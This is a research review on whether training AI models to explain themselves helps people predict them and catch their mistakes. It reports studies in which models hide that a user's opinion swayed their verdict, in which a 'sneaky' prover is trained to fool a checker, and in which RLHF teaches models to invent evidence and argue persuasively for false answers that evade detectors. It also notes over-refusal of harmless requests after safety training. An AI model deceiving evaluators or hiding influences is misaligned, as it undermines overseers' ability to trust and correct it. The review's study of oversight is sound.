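Developers can also use a counterfactual simulation score to train a model. If they reward the model whenever its explanation lets someone predict its answer to a changed question, it should learn to give more predictive explanations. They can also reward explanations that let someone check the answer. Researchers have tried both, with mixed success.

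### How much untrained explanations help

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defined two measures for a language model's self-explanations. *Generality* is the variety of new inputs for which an explanation lets a reader infer the model's answer. *Precision* is how often those inferences match the model's actual answers.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers yes when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

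Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain from an explanation by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 follow-up questions right without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. A predictor that went from 90 to 93 would have the same normalised gain, though its raw gain would be only 3 points.

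Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model classified cases from seven datasets, for example by judging whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted that model's answers to cases that differed in one or two details. Explanations from all 18 models improved these predictions, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%.

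Most of that benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. But a predictor can evidently get most of the benefit from any sensible argument for the same answer.

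Hong and Roth's experiment with questions about a passage gave a similar result. Step-by-step reasoning raised the predictor's exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. When the predictor used one Llama model's reasoning to predict two other models, the average gain was 18 points, compared with 20 points from those models' own reasoning. Much of the reasoning's value therefore seems to come from what it reveals about the passage, which all the models had read.

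People gained much less than AI predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. The researchers use this case to show how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

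Between 5% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

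Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score as a training incentive. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on a closely related score in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

Hase and Potts first added a cue to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model answered the question with the cue and without it. A second model read the reasoning the first model gave with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state what had influenced it, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Hase and Potts then trained the first model to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that had failed.

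On logic questions, the predictor originally detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training, it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Simply asking a model for faithful reasoning was much less effective.

In one question, someone who had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, asked whether this was morally unacceptable. The prompt ended with the user's opinion that it wasn't. The untrained model agreed. It mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but didn't acknowledge that the opinion had affected its answer. The trained model gave the same answer, but first reasoned that most people would call the act unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

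The training changed the model's explanation without making the model less sycophantic. Hase and Potts say that a model trained this way may keep relying on cues, because their training rewards it only for reporting them.

Such an admission could still help someone catch mistakes. Every question in these experiments had one right answer and one wrong answer, so when a cue changed the model's answer, exactly one of its two answers was right. Suppose the model would have answered 80% of those questions correctly without the cue. With the cue, it would answer only 20% correctly, and a person who reversed every answer that came with an admission would be right 80% of the time.

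But that works only if the cues are less reliable than the model's own judgement. If the professor is usually right, the person should keep the answer. The admission lets her predict what the model would have said without the professor's suggestion, but she also needs to know how often the professor is right to decide which answer to believe. Hase and Potts didn't test whether anyone caught more mistakes.

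Their method helped much less with ordinary follow-up questions, such as asking which of several things is the least common instead of the most common. To stop the predictor from solving these questions itself, they kept only those on which it disagreed with the model about the right answer. Training raised the predictor's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from its reasoning.

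Training on planted cues didn't improve predictions on ordinary follow-up questions, nor did training on those questions improve predictions on planted cues. Training on planted cues also did little for cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The models usually lost 1 or 2 points of accuracy on the task itself, though Hase and Potts suspect that also rewarding right answers could prevent this.

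### A predictable model with a bad rule

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose stated policy is to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model follows this policy, anyone can predict every refusal, but the policy is terrible. The model would refuse to discuss the history of bomb disposal but give instructions for making a poison.

Pres and colleagues point out that this explanation would still be useful for monitoring, because it shows where the model will refuse too much or too little. That is true for someone who already has a view about which requests deserve a refusal. Like the loan officer, she can list the model's mistakes before it makes them. Someone who relies on the model to decide what is dangerous would predict its behavior just as well but find no mistakes.

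The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to describe how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those involving private information. Separately, they gave it requests of those kinds. Several AI judges then scored whether its responses followed its stated rule.

When the rule and the responses disagree, *explanation training* changes the rule to fit the responses, and *behaviour training* does the reverse. Pres and colleagues tried each method alone and then both together.

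| What training changed | Normalised gain from reading the rule | Harmful requests that succeeded | Requests forbidden by the rule that the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 15% | 36% |
| The rule | 81% | somewhat under 15% | 92% |
| The responses | −29% | 0.5% | 62% |
| Both | 66% | 3.5% | 91% |

Pres and colleagues present this as a trade-off between predictability and safety, but part of it comes from the way the score works. Without seeing any rule, a predictor was right about the untrained model 73.0% of the time and about the behaviour-trained model 78.5% of the time. Behaviour training had therefore made the model easier to predict. But its normalised gain of −29% implies that a predictor who did read the rule was right only

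0.785 − 0.29 × (1 − 0.785) = 72%

of the time. The same calculation gives about 95% after explanation training. The untrained rules were vague, and behaviour training pushed the model towards a general caution that a predictor could guess without help. Reading a vague rule only got in the way.

The safety figures count how many harmful requests got through, so they also don't measure whether a person would notice a harmful response. Some of the improvement may come from overcaution, since the behaviour-trained model refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

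### Making an explanation true by changing the model

Behaviour training can make an explanation accurate by changing the model while leaving the explanation's wording the same. Developers can do something similar without training, by putting the explanation into the prompt. Limpijankit and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations predicted its medical advice poorly. Only 51% to 59% of the suggestions that an explanation led people to expect appeared in the model's answers to similar patients. When the researchers included the explanation in the prompt, the model followed it every time.

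This is reasonable if the explanation describes a good policy. Llama's vague rules about avoiding harm were better than some of its behaviour, so training it to follow them made it safer. But the reward depends only on whether the response agrees with the stated rule, so if a model has stated the bomb rule, the reward will favour responses that obey it.

A reward for agreement can also push models towards rules that nothing could contradict. In early trials, the models often gave "be safe" as their principle for every situation. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and used judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who would be less likely to agree that a response satisfied a vague rule. This didn't work well for Qwen3-8B, another small model. It complied with almost every request, so its responses gave little information about where a rule's limits should be,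 and its explanations improved only slightly.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers could compare the model's explanations with the truth as well as with its behaviour. They taught a model about 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For half the coins, the model saw only sequences of flips. It learned to produce realistic sequences for them but couldn't state their probabilities.

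Pres and colleagues then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips. They measured the match with R², which is 1 when the stated values are perfect and below 0 when they are less accurate than always giving the average. On the coins used in this training, R² for the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. R² for the true probabilities rose more, from −0.40 to 0.60, although the reward did not depend on them.

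Training a model to give explanations that help people predict its behaviour can also make those explanations more truthful about the world, if the behaviour is already close to correct. If the model had learned that a fair coin lands heads 80% of the time, the same reward would have taught it to report 80%, and a reader would need to know something about the coin to see the mistake.

### Explanations that help weak predictors and mislead strong ones

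In experiments with planted cues and coins, researchers know in advance what causes the model's behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for explanations of odd behaviour in real conversations with users.

For example, Google's Gemma had to explain some code containing a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma got the range wrong, typically saying it was 2 to 9. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model. An AI investigator tried several edits to the prompt and found that renaming the inputs "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30.

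The researchers collected thousands of investigations like this and used them to train two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. In one version of the training, a model was given its own response and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved on new conversations, conversations from a different source and planted cues. On new conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model given the same material.

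The trained models don't seem to have improved through introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, the Llama model predicted Qwen just as well as Qwen did. This conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, but the tasks were very different.

In the other version, models learned to explain in their own words why they had behaved as they did. Five predictors of varying strength then used these explanations to guess the effects of edits. The explanations helped none of the predictors before training, but afterward they helped the weakest ones and made the strongest ones worse. The models had learned to write confident, specific accounts that were often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a lot from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation could replace a good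 guess with a bad one.

The results on planted opinions show how this kind of training can go wrong. Users stated their own view, then asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly. The table shows how often each model's explanation attributed its verdict to the user's view.

| | The view had made no difference | The view had changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
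| Qwen 8B, trained | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen 397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 397B, trained | 31% | 61% |

The trained 8B model confessed almost as often when it had nothing to confess as when it did, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.08, so counting its confessions alone would overstate its honesty. The larger model's sensitivity was about 0.78, so its confessions carried some information. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to explain the Qwen models' verdicts, it attributed them to the user's view every time.

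These results are hard to reconcile with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found for untrained explanations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference. A patient record has a handful of details, and an explanation that identifies the important ones will usually apply to the next patient. In a long conversation, an odd response has many plausible causes, and most of them are wrong.

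None of the predictors were people. If people behave like these models, trained explanations would help novices predict what a model will do but mislead experts, who usually oversee it. That is a guess, but it would be a bad outcome, and a test with a single weak predictor would not detect it.

### Training answers that a weaker checker can follow

The other approach is to reward a model for producing answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution *legible* if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

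"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" reports that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to evaluate. In the paper's alternative, a small model, the verifier, judges whether solutions are correct. A larger model, the prover, writes them, and before each problem it is told to be either helpful or sneaky. The prover gets the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when it is helpful, or with a wrong one when it is sneaky.

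In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the prover's work from all earlier rounds, then trained the prover against the improved verifier. They aimed for *completeness*, which means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and *soundness*, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

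The sneaky role is meant to provide soundness. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver rewarded by an untrained judge learned to insert fake comments in its solutions. A verifier trained on deliberately deceptive solutions should be harder to exploit in that way.

The training worked for people as well as for the verifier, which surprised the researchers. As it went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result is a little ambiguous because the helpful prover was also solving more problems correctly, so someone who accepted all its solutions would have become more accurate too. The second result means the method also produced a model that was better at fooling people, and anyone using the method would have to keep that model under control.

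Training for legibility as well as correctness improved the helpful prover's accuracy, but by less than training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a *legibility tax*.

They also distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasons, and note that either can exist without the other. A legible solution lets someone check the answer, however the model found it. Fok and Weld made the same point about a path drawn through a maze. The reward doesn't encourage the prover to reveal how it would handle a different problem.

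*Critic models* point out flaws in an answer without changing it. Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 developed this approach, which depends on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues showed that a critic that can find a mistake may still fail to convince a judge. Someone who reads a critique learns about that answer but may learn very little about what the model will do next.

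### When training rewards approval

Most training from human feedback rewards a model for giving answers people approve of, rather than for helping people predict its behaviour or check its answers. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

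This can go wrong even if nobody intends it. Suppose people accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Out of 100 answers they approve 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, or 65 in all. The model can raise this to 70 by answering ten more questions correctly:

60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4 = 70.

Or it can get no better at the task and make its wrong answers persuasive enough for people to accept half of them:

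50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 = 70.

The reward is the same in both cases.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something close to the second case. Their models either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. Evaluators, who earned more for judging correctly, had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

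For the passages, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and another that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
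|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple tests for programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more correct. The last column compares only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the tasks hadn't become harder. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, more often than if they had guessed at random.

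The trained models learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, so partly wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that identifies deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly in another model, but it did no better than chance on these unintended deceptions.

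The models were small even by 2024 standards, and three minutes is a short time to check a passage of several thousand words. But newer work by Zhu and colleagues had a similar result. They found that a preference-based training stage made a small model's wrong answers harder for AI raters to recognise.

Kirchner and Wen and their colleagues all rewarded models for convincing a checker, but the two groups got opposite results. The main difference is that Kirchner and colleagues knew which answers were right. Their helpful prover got more reward for any correct solution than for even the most convincing wrong one, and their verifier kept learning from its mistakes. Wen and colleagues' models could get as much reward for a persuasive mistake as for a right answer. Kirchner's protection is available only where someone can establish the right answer, at least during training, but people most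 need help checking answers when nobody can establish which are right.

### Training for one goal and testing the other

None of these experiments trained a model for one goal and then tested people on the other.

| | What earned a reward | Tested prediction | Tested whether people caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts | Reasoning that let a model predict the answer to a changed question | Yes | No |
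| Pres and colleagues | Agreement between a stated rule and responses | Yes | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Correct solutions that convinced a small verifier | No | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Expected human approval | No | Yes |

Pres and colleagues come closest to testing whether training a model to explain itself better also exposes its mistakes, since they trained for predictability and measured safety. But a model can become safer without its remaining mistakes becoming easier to see.

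The missing experiment would take one model and change its explanations but not its answers. Otherwise, a model might do better on either test just by giving different answers, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets. Karvonen and colleagues tried a suitable method in a small follow-up. They penalised a model for departing from its original responses to ordinary prompts, and its behaviour stayed almost the same while it learned to answer questions about itself.

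One copy of the model would then earn a reward whenever its explanation let a predictor foresee its answer to a changed question. A second copy would earn a reward whenever a small checker, after reading the explanation, correctly accepted or rejected the answer. This second reward differs from Kirchner's reward for the helpful prover because the second copy couldn't correct a wrong answer and would have to explain it in a way that let the checker see the mistake.

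People would then take both tests with explanations from each copy and from the original model. If the first copy's explanations made people better at predicting the model but more willing to accept its wrong answers, that would be direct evidence that training for one goal harms the other. The test should include plenty of wrong answers with no planted cue, because an admission that a professor's opinion changed the answer is an unusually obvious warning. The participants should include both novices and experts, because Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations had opposite effects on weak and strong predictors.

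## Does learning where a model fails serve both goals?

An explanation that serves both goals can come from someone who has tested the model, rather than from the model itself. After testing a hospital's scan tool, a clinical safety officer might tell the radiologists that it often mistakes old, healed bleeds for fresh ones. That warning helps them predict what the tool will do with the next old bleed and recognize which answers to doubt.

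Suppose 20 of the 100 scans show an old bleed and nothing else, and the tool wrongly answers "yes" to 15 of them. Someone who knows about this weakness can predict that the tool will answer "yes" to all 20 and be right 15 times. She can also reject every "yes" on these scans, which catches 15 of the tool's 20 mistakes without rejecting any right answers.

A vaguer warning may help people correct the tool's mistakes without helping them predict its answers. Suppose the officer reports instead that the tool is wrong on 15 of the 20 scans from a new machine. Anyone who can tell which machine made a scan can reverse those 20 answers, which corrects 15 mistakes and makes 5 right answers wrong. But they can't predict whether the tool will answer yes or no for one of these scans unless they have some idea of the right answer.

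### Error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. The model's *decision boundary* instead separates the cases it gives one answer from those it gives another. In Chen, Feng and colleagues' notation, the error boundary describes z and the decision boundary describes g.

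Bansal, Nushi and colleagues expected people to learn an error boundary more easily if it was simple and had few exceptions. For example, "wrong about older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than a rule that also includes younger patients with low blood pressure. If a boundary has no exceptions, the model is always wrong on one side and always right on the other.

They tested this with an assembly-line game on Mechanical Turk. An AI called Marvin said whether each object was defective, and players chose whether to accept its verdict. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also press a button that computed the right answer, which earned nothing. If Marvin was right with probability p, accepting its verdict paid off only when

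4p − 16(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p had to be above 80%.

Players saw the result of each round and gradually learned when to overrule Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. It took her about 45 rounds to start playing well, and she eventually worked out that colour didn't matter.

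Players earned more when one description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's failures than when they needed two. They did worse when the objects had more features. Exceptions also made learning harder, but players still improved when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the description, as long as it was right about everything else. When it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

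The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's verdict on the other objects now earned an average of only

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

instead of 4, so players had less reason to trust it. The researchers also discarded the worst-performing quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

The game shows that someone can catch a model's mistakes without being able to predict its answers. The researchers generated the decision boundary at random, and players weren't supposed to learn which objects were defective. A player who knew that Marvin was always wrong about small circles could avoid all its mistakes, but she couldn't predict whether it would call the next small circle defective. She also didn't need to know anything about the subject, because she learned about Marvin's errors from earlier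 rounds and got the right answers by pressing the button.

### Telling people about a model's weaknesses

Marvin's players spent dozens of rounds finding a pattern that one sentence could have described. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether such descriptions help. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds.

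Each person saw 30 cases, 20 of them ordinary and 10 from two weak spots of the AI. The researchers simulated an AI that was wrong on 1 of the ordinary cases and 7 of the weak-spot cases. In the review task, the weak spots were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two pairs of similar species. One group of participants worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and, for cases in the weak spots, a description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

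The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who worked alone could usually tell the red-bellied species from the red-headed one, but people who saw the AI's answers without the descriptions did significantly worse, because they trusted its mistakes. Those who also saw the descriptions avoided most of this drop.

With satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time on their own and could find the AI's mistakes without a warning. With hotel reviews, the descriptions didn't improve accuracy in the weak spots. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review was either real or fake, so a person could have reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared and accepted it otherwise. She would have been right on

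19 + 3 + 4 = 26

of the 30 reviews, or 87%. People who saw the descriptions averaged about 69%, which was less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues use these same hotel-review and bird experiments to show when people and AI work well together. In *When humans and AI work best together*, an MIT Sloan article about their research, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be why the bird experiment succeeded. But its 90% accuracy seems to come from the group that saw the descriptions, so those warnings may also have helped.

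Across all 30 cases, people with descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on the reviews and birds, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Cabrera and colleagues also think that the descriptions made people more willing to trust the AI on ordinary cases, where it was right 95% of the time. The evidence for this is weaker, since the bird experiment found no significant difference on those cases between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the answers. If the effect is real, people may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe, and then miss any weakness the developers haven't found.

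Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses also improved performance in a dynamic control task, where conditions keep changing as people work.

### Finding patterns worth teaching

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search for a model's weaknesses. Their algorithm looked for groups of similar cases in which people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did, and a language model described each group. Teaching people these descriptions made them more accurate when an AI helped them classify images, but not when GPT-3.5 Turbo helped them answer exam questions.

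Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the method had failed with the language model. They measured how useful a pattern would be in two ways:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it.

The scan tool's trouble with old bleeds has a coverage of 15 ÷ 20 = 75% and an error ratio of 15 ÷ 5 = 3. A pattern such as "complex problems" might cover most of a model's errors but still be a poor warning if the model solved most complex problems.

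The researchers sorted school maths problems into 49 skills and looked for those where the model was wrong at least a third of the time (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who learned that weakness would have no warning of the rest of GPT-4o's mistakes. Both models are now old, and other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more, but the comparison suggests that better models may have fewer simple failure patterns to teach.

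Even when a model's mistakes follow patterns, those patterns can also be hard to describe automatically. The researchers rated how well generated descriptions matched the known weaknesses on a five-point scale, and the method from Mozannar and colleagues never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

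Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching experiment with 20 people, using the original descriptions. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each question, both before and after the teaching. Eighteen of the 20 anticipated the model's failures more accurately after the teaching. But there was no untaught group, and people saw the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

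The teaching also led people to apply patterns where they didn't belong. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. People can remember a description perfectly and still misjudge which cases it covers.

Stringham and colleagues prefer this measure to the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, because someone may know that a model will probably fail and still be unable to answer the question herself. That could explain the earlier negative result, but it also limits how useful the knowledge is. Marvin's players could press a button to get the right answer, whereas the warning helps someone facing a hard exam question only if she can leave it unanswered or ask somebody else.

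Participants also didn't have to predict what the model would answer. On a multiple-choice question, a person can know that the model will probably be wrong without knowing which wrong answer it will choose.

### What the pooled experiments show

Researchers combine experiments with different tasks and scales by converting their results into a common unit. The meta-analyses here use *Hedges' g*:

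g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s.

M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. If people average 72% with explanations and 70% without them, and s is 10 points, g is about 0.2.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues measured synergy by comparing the score of people working with AI (M₁) with that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (M₂). Across 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, g averaged −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07. It was 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI alone, but −0.54 when the AI was better. Showing people explanations made no significant difference to g.

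In a University of Bamberg meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's answers with people who also saw explanations. Across 7,706 participants, the explanations improved accuracy by g = 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one point.

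Even this estimate may be too high, because studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. The average benefit was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between feature-importance explanations, similar examples and explanations of what would have changed the answer.

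Since these figures measure overall accuracy, they can hide an effect on error detection. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people 5 points more accurate when it is right but 20 points less accurate when it is wrong. The overall change is

0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 20 = 0.

The meta-analysis would record no effect, although people had become much worse at catching mistakes. Haag also excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's answers, so the results don't show whether the explanations helped with that.

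### Explanations with feedback

Perhaps explanations did so little because people rarely found out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had experiments with *outcome feedback*, which means telling people the right answer after they have made a decision. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback.

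The table shows synergy in the experiments that gave people explanations. A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model.

| | Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People who had explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but the interval included zero. The estimated difference between having and not having feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Experiments without explanations showed no sign that feedback mattered.

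It makes sense that highlights and feedback would work better together. Someone who sees which words a model relied on and then learns the right answer can discover, for example, that the model is usually right about hotel reviews when it highlights "Chicago". After enough feedback, the highlight can remind her of that pattern, though it doesn't itself show how often the model is right.

But none of these studies compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so the link is only a correlation, and other differences between the experiments could have affected synergy. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but factors that nobody recorded could still explain the link.

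The 24 comparisons with both explanations and feedback also come from only four studies. One is the experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues on product reviews and law questions, where people and the AI performed about equally well alone and so had a better chance of doing better together. Explanations there added little benefit beyond the AI's answer and confidence score, so they probably weren't responsible for the synergy.

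People in the apartment experiments learned the real price of each practice apartment, but many still trusted the model's price for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Feedback on ordinary cases may teach people that a model is reliable without showing them where it fails.

Learning from feedback also takes longer when the model is good. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a person who sees 30 cases will see an average of 1.5 mistakes. If one pattern accounts for a fifth of the mistakes, she will need to see about

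10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.20) = 1,000 cases

before she has seen ten examples of it. Someone like the safety officer could look through a thousand past cases at once and give her the pattern in a sentence.

### When the failures are hard to learn

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared the effects of different patterns of AI error. The experiments with Marvin suggest that people will struggle when a model's mistakes are scattered. Mistakes can be scattered because the model has missed a real pattern in the world, or because it uses information the person can't see, so two cases that look identical to her differ in the model's inputs.

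Sometimes nobody has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Fok and Weld, for example, describe defendants whose files look the same. A judge could learn that the forecast is wrong for 30% of these defendants, but not which forecasts to reject.

Updates can make a learned pattern misleading. Suppose a scan tool is wrong on all 20 scans from a new machine and right on the other 80. A radiologist who knows this accepts the 80 answers and reads the 20 scans herself. If she gets 18 of them right, the final total is 98. Then an update fixes all 20 mistakes but introduces 10 new ones among the other 80 scans. The tool's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but if the radiologist keeps working the same way, only

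70 + 18 = 88

of the final answers will be right.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend training new versions to avoid mistakes on cases the old version got right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving people new descriptions with each update, but people would have to forget the old patterns as well as learn the new ones. At least four of the five weak skills that Stringham and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo did not meet their threshold for weakness in GPT-4o. Someone who switched models and kept following the old list would avoid using the AI on problems it could now usually solve.

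Feedback is least useful when the outcome comes late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then it may have replaced the model. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Loan officers who study approved loans for years could therefore discover that the model wrongly approves people who recently went bankrupt, but still know very little about whom it wrongly rejects.
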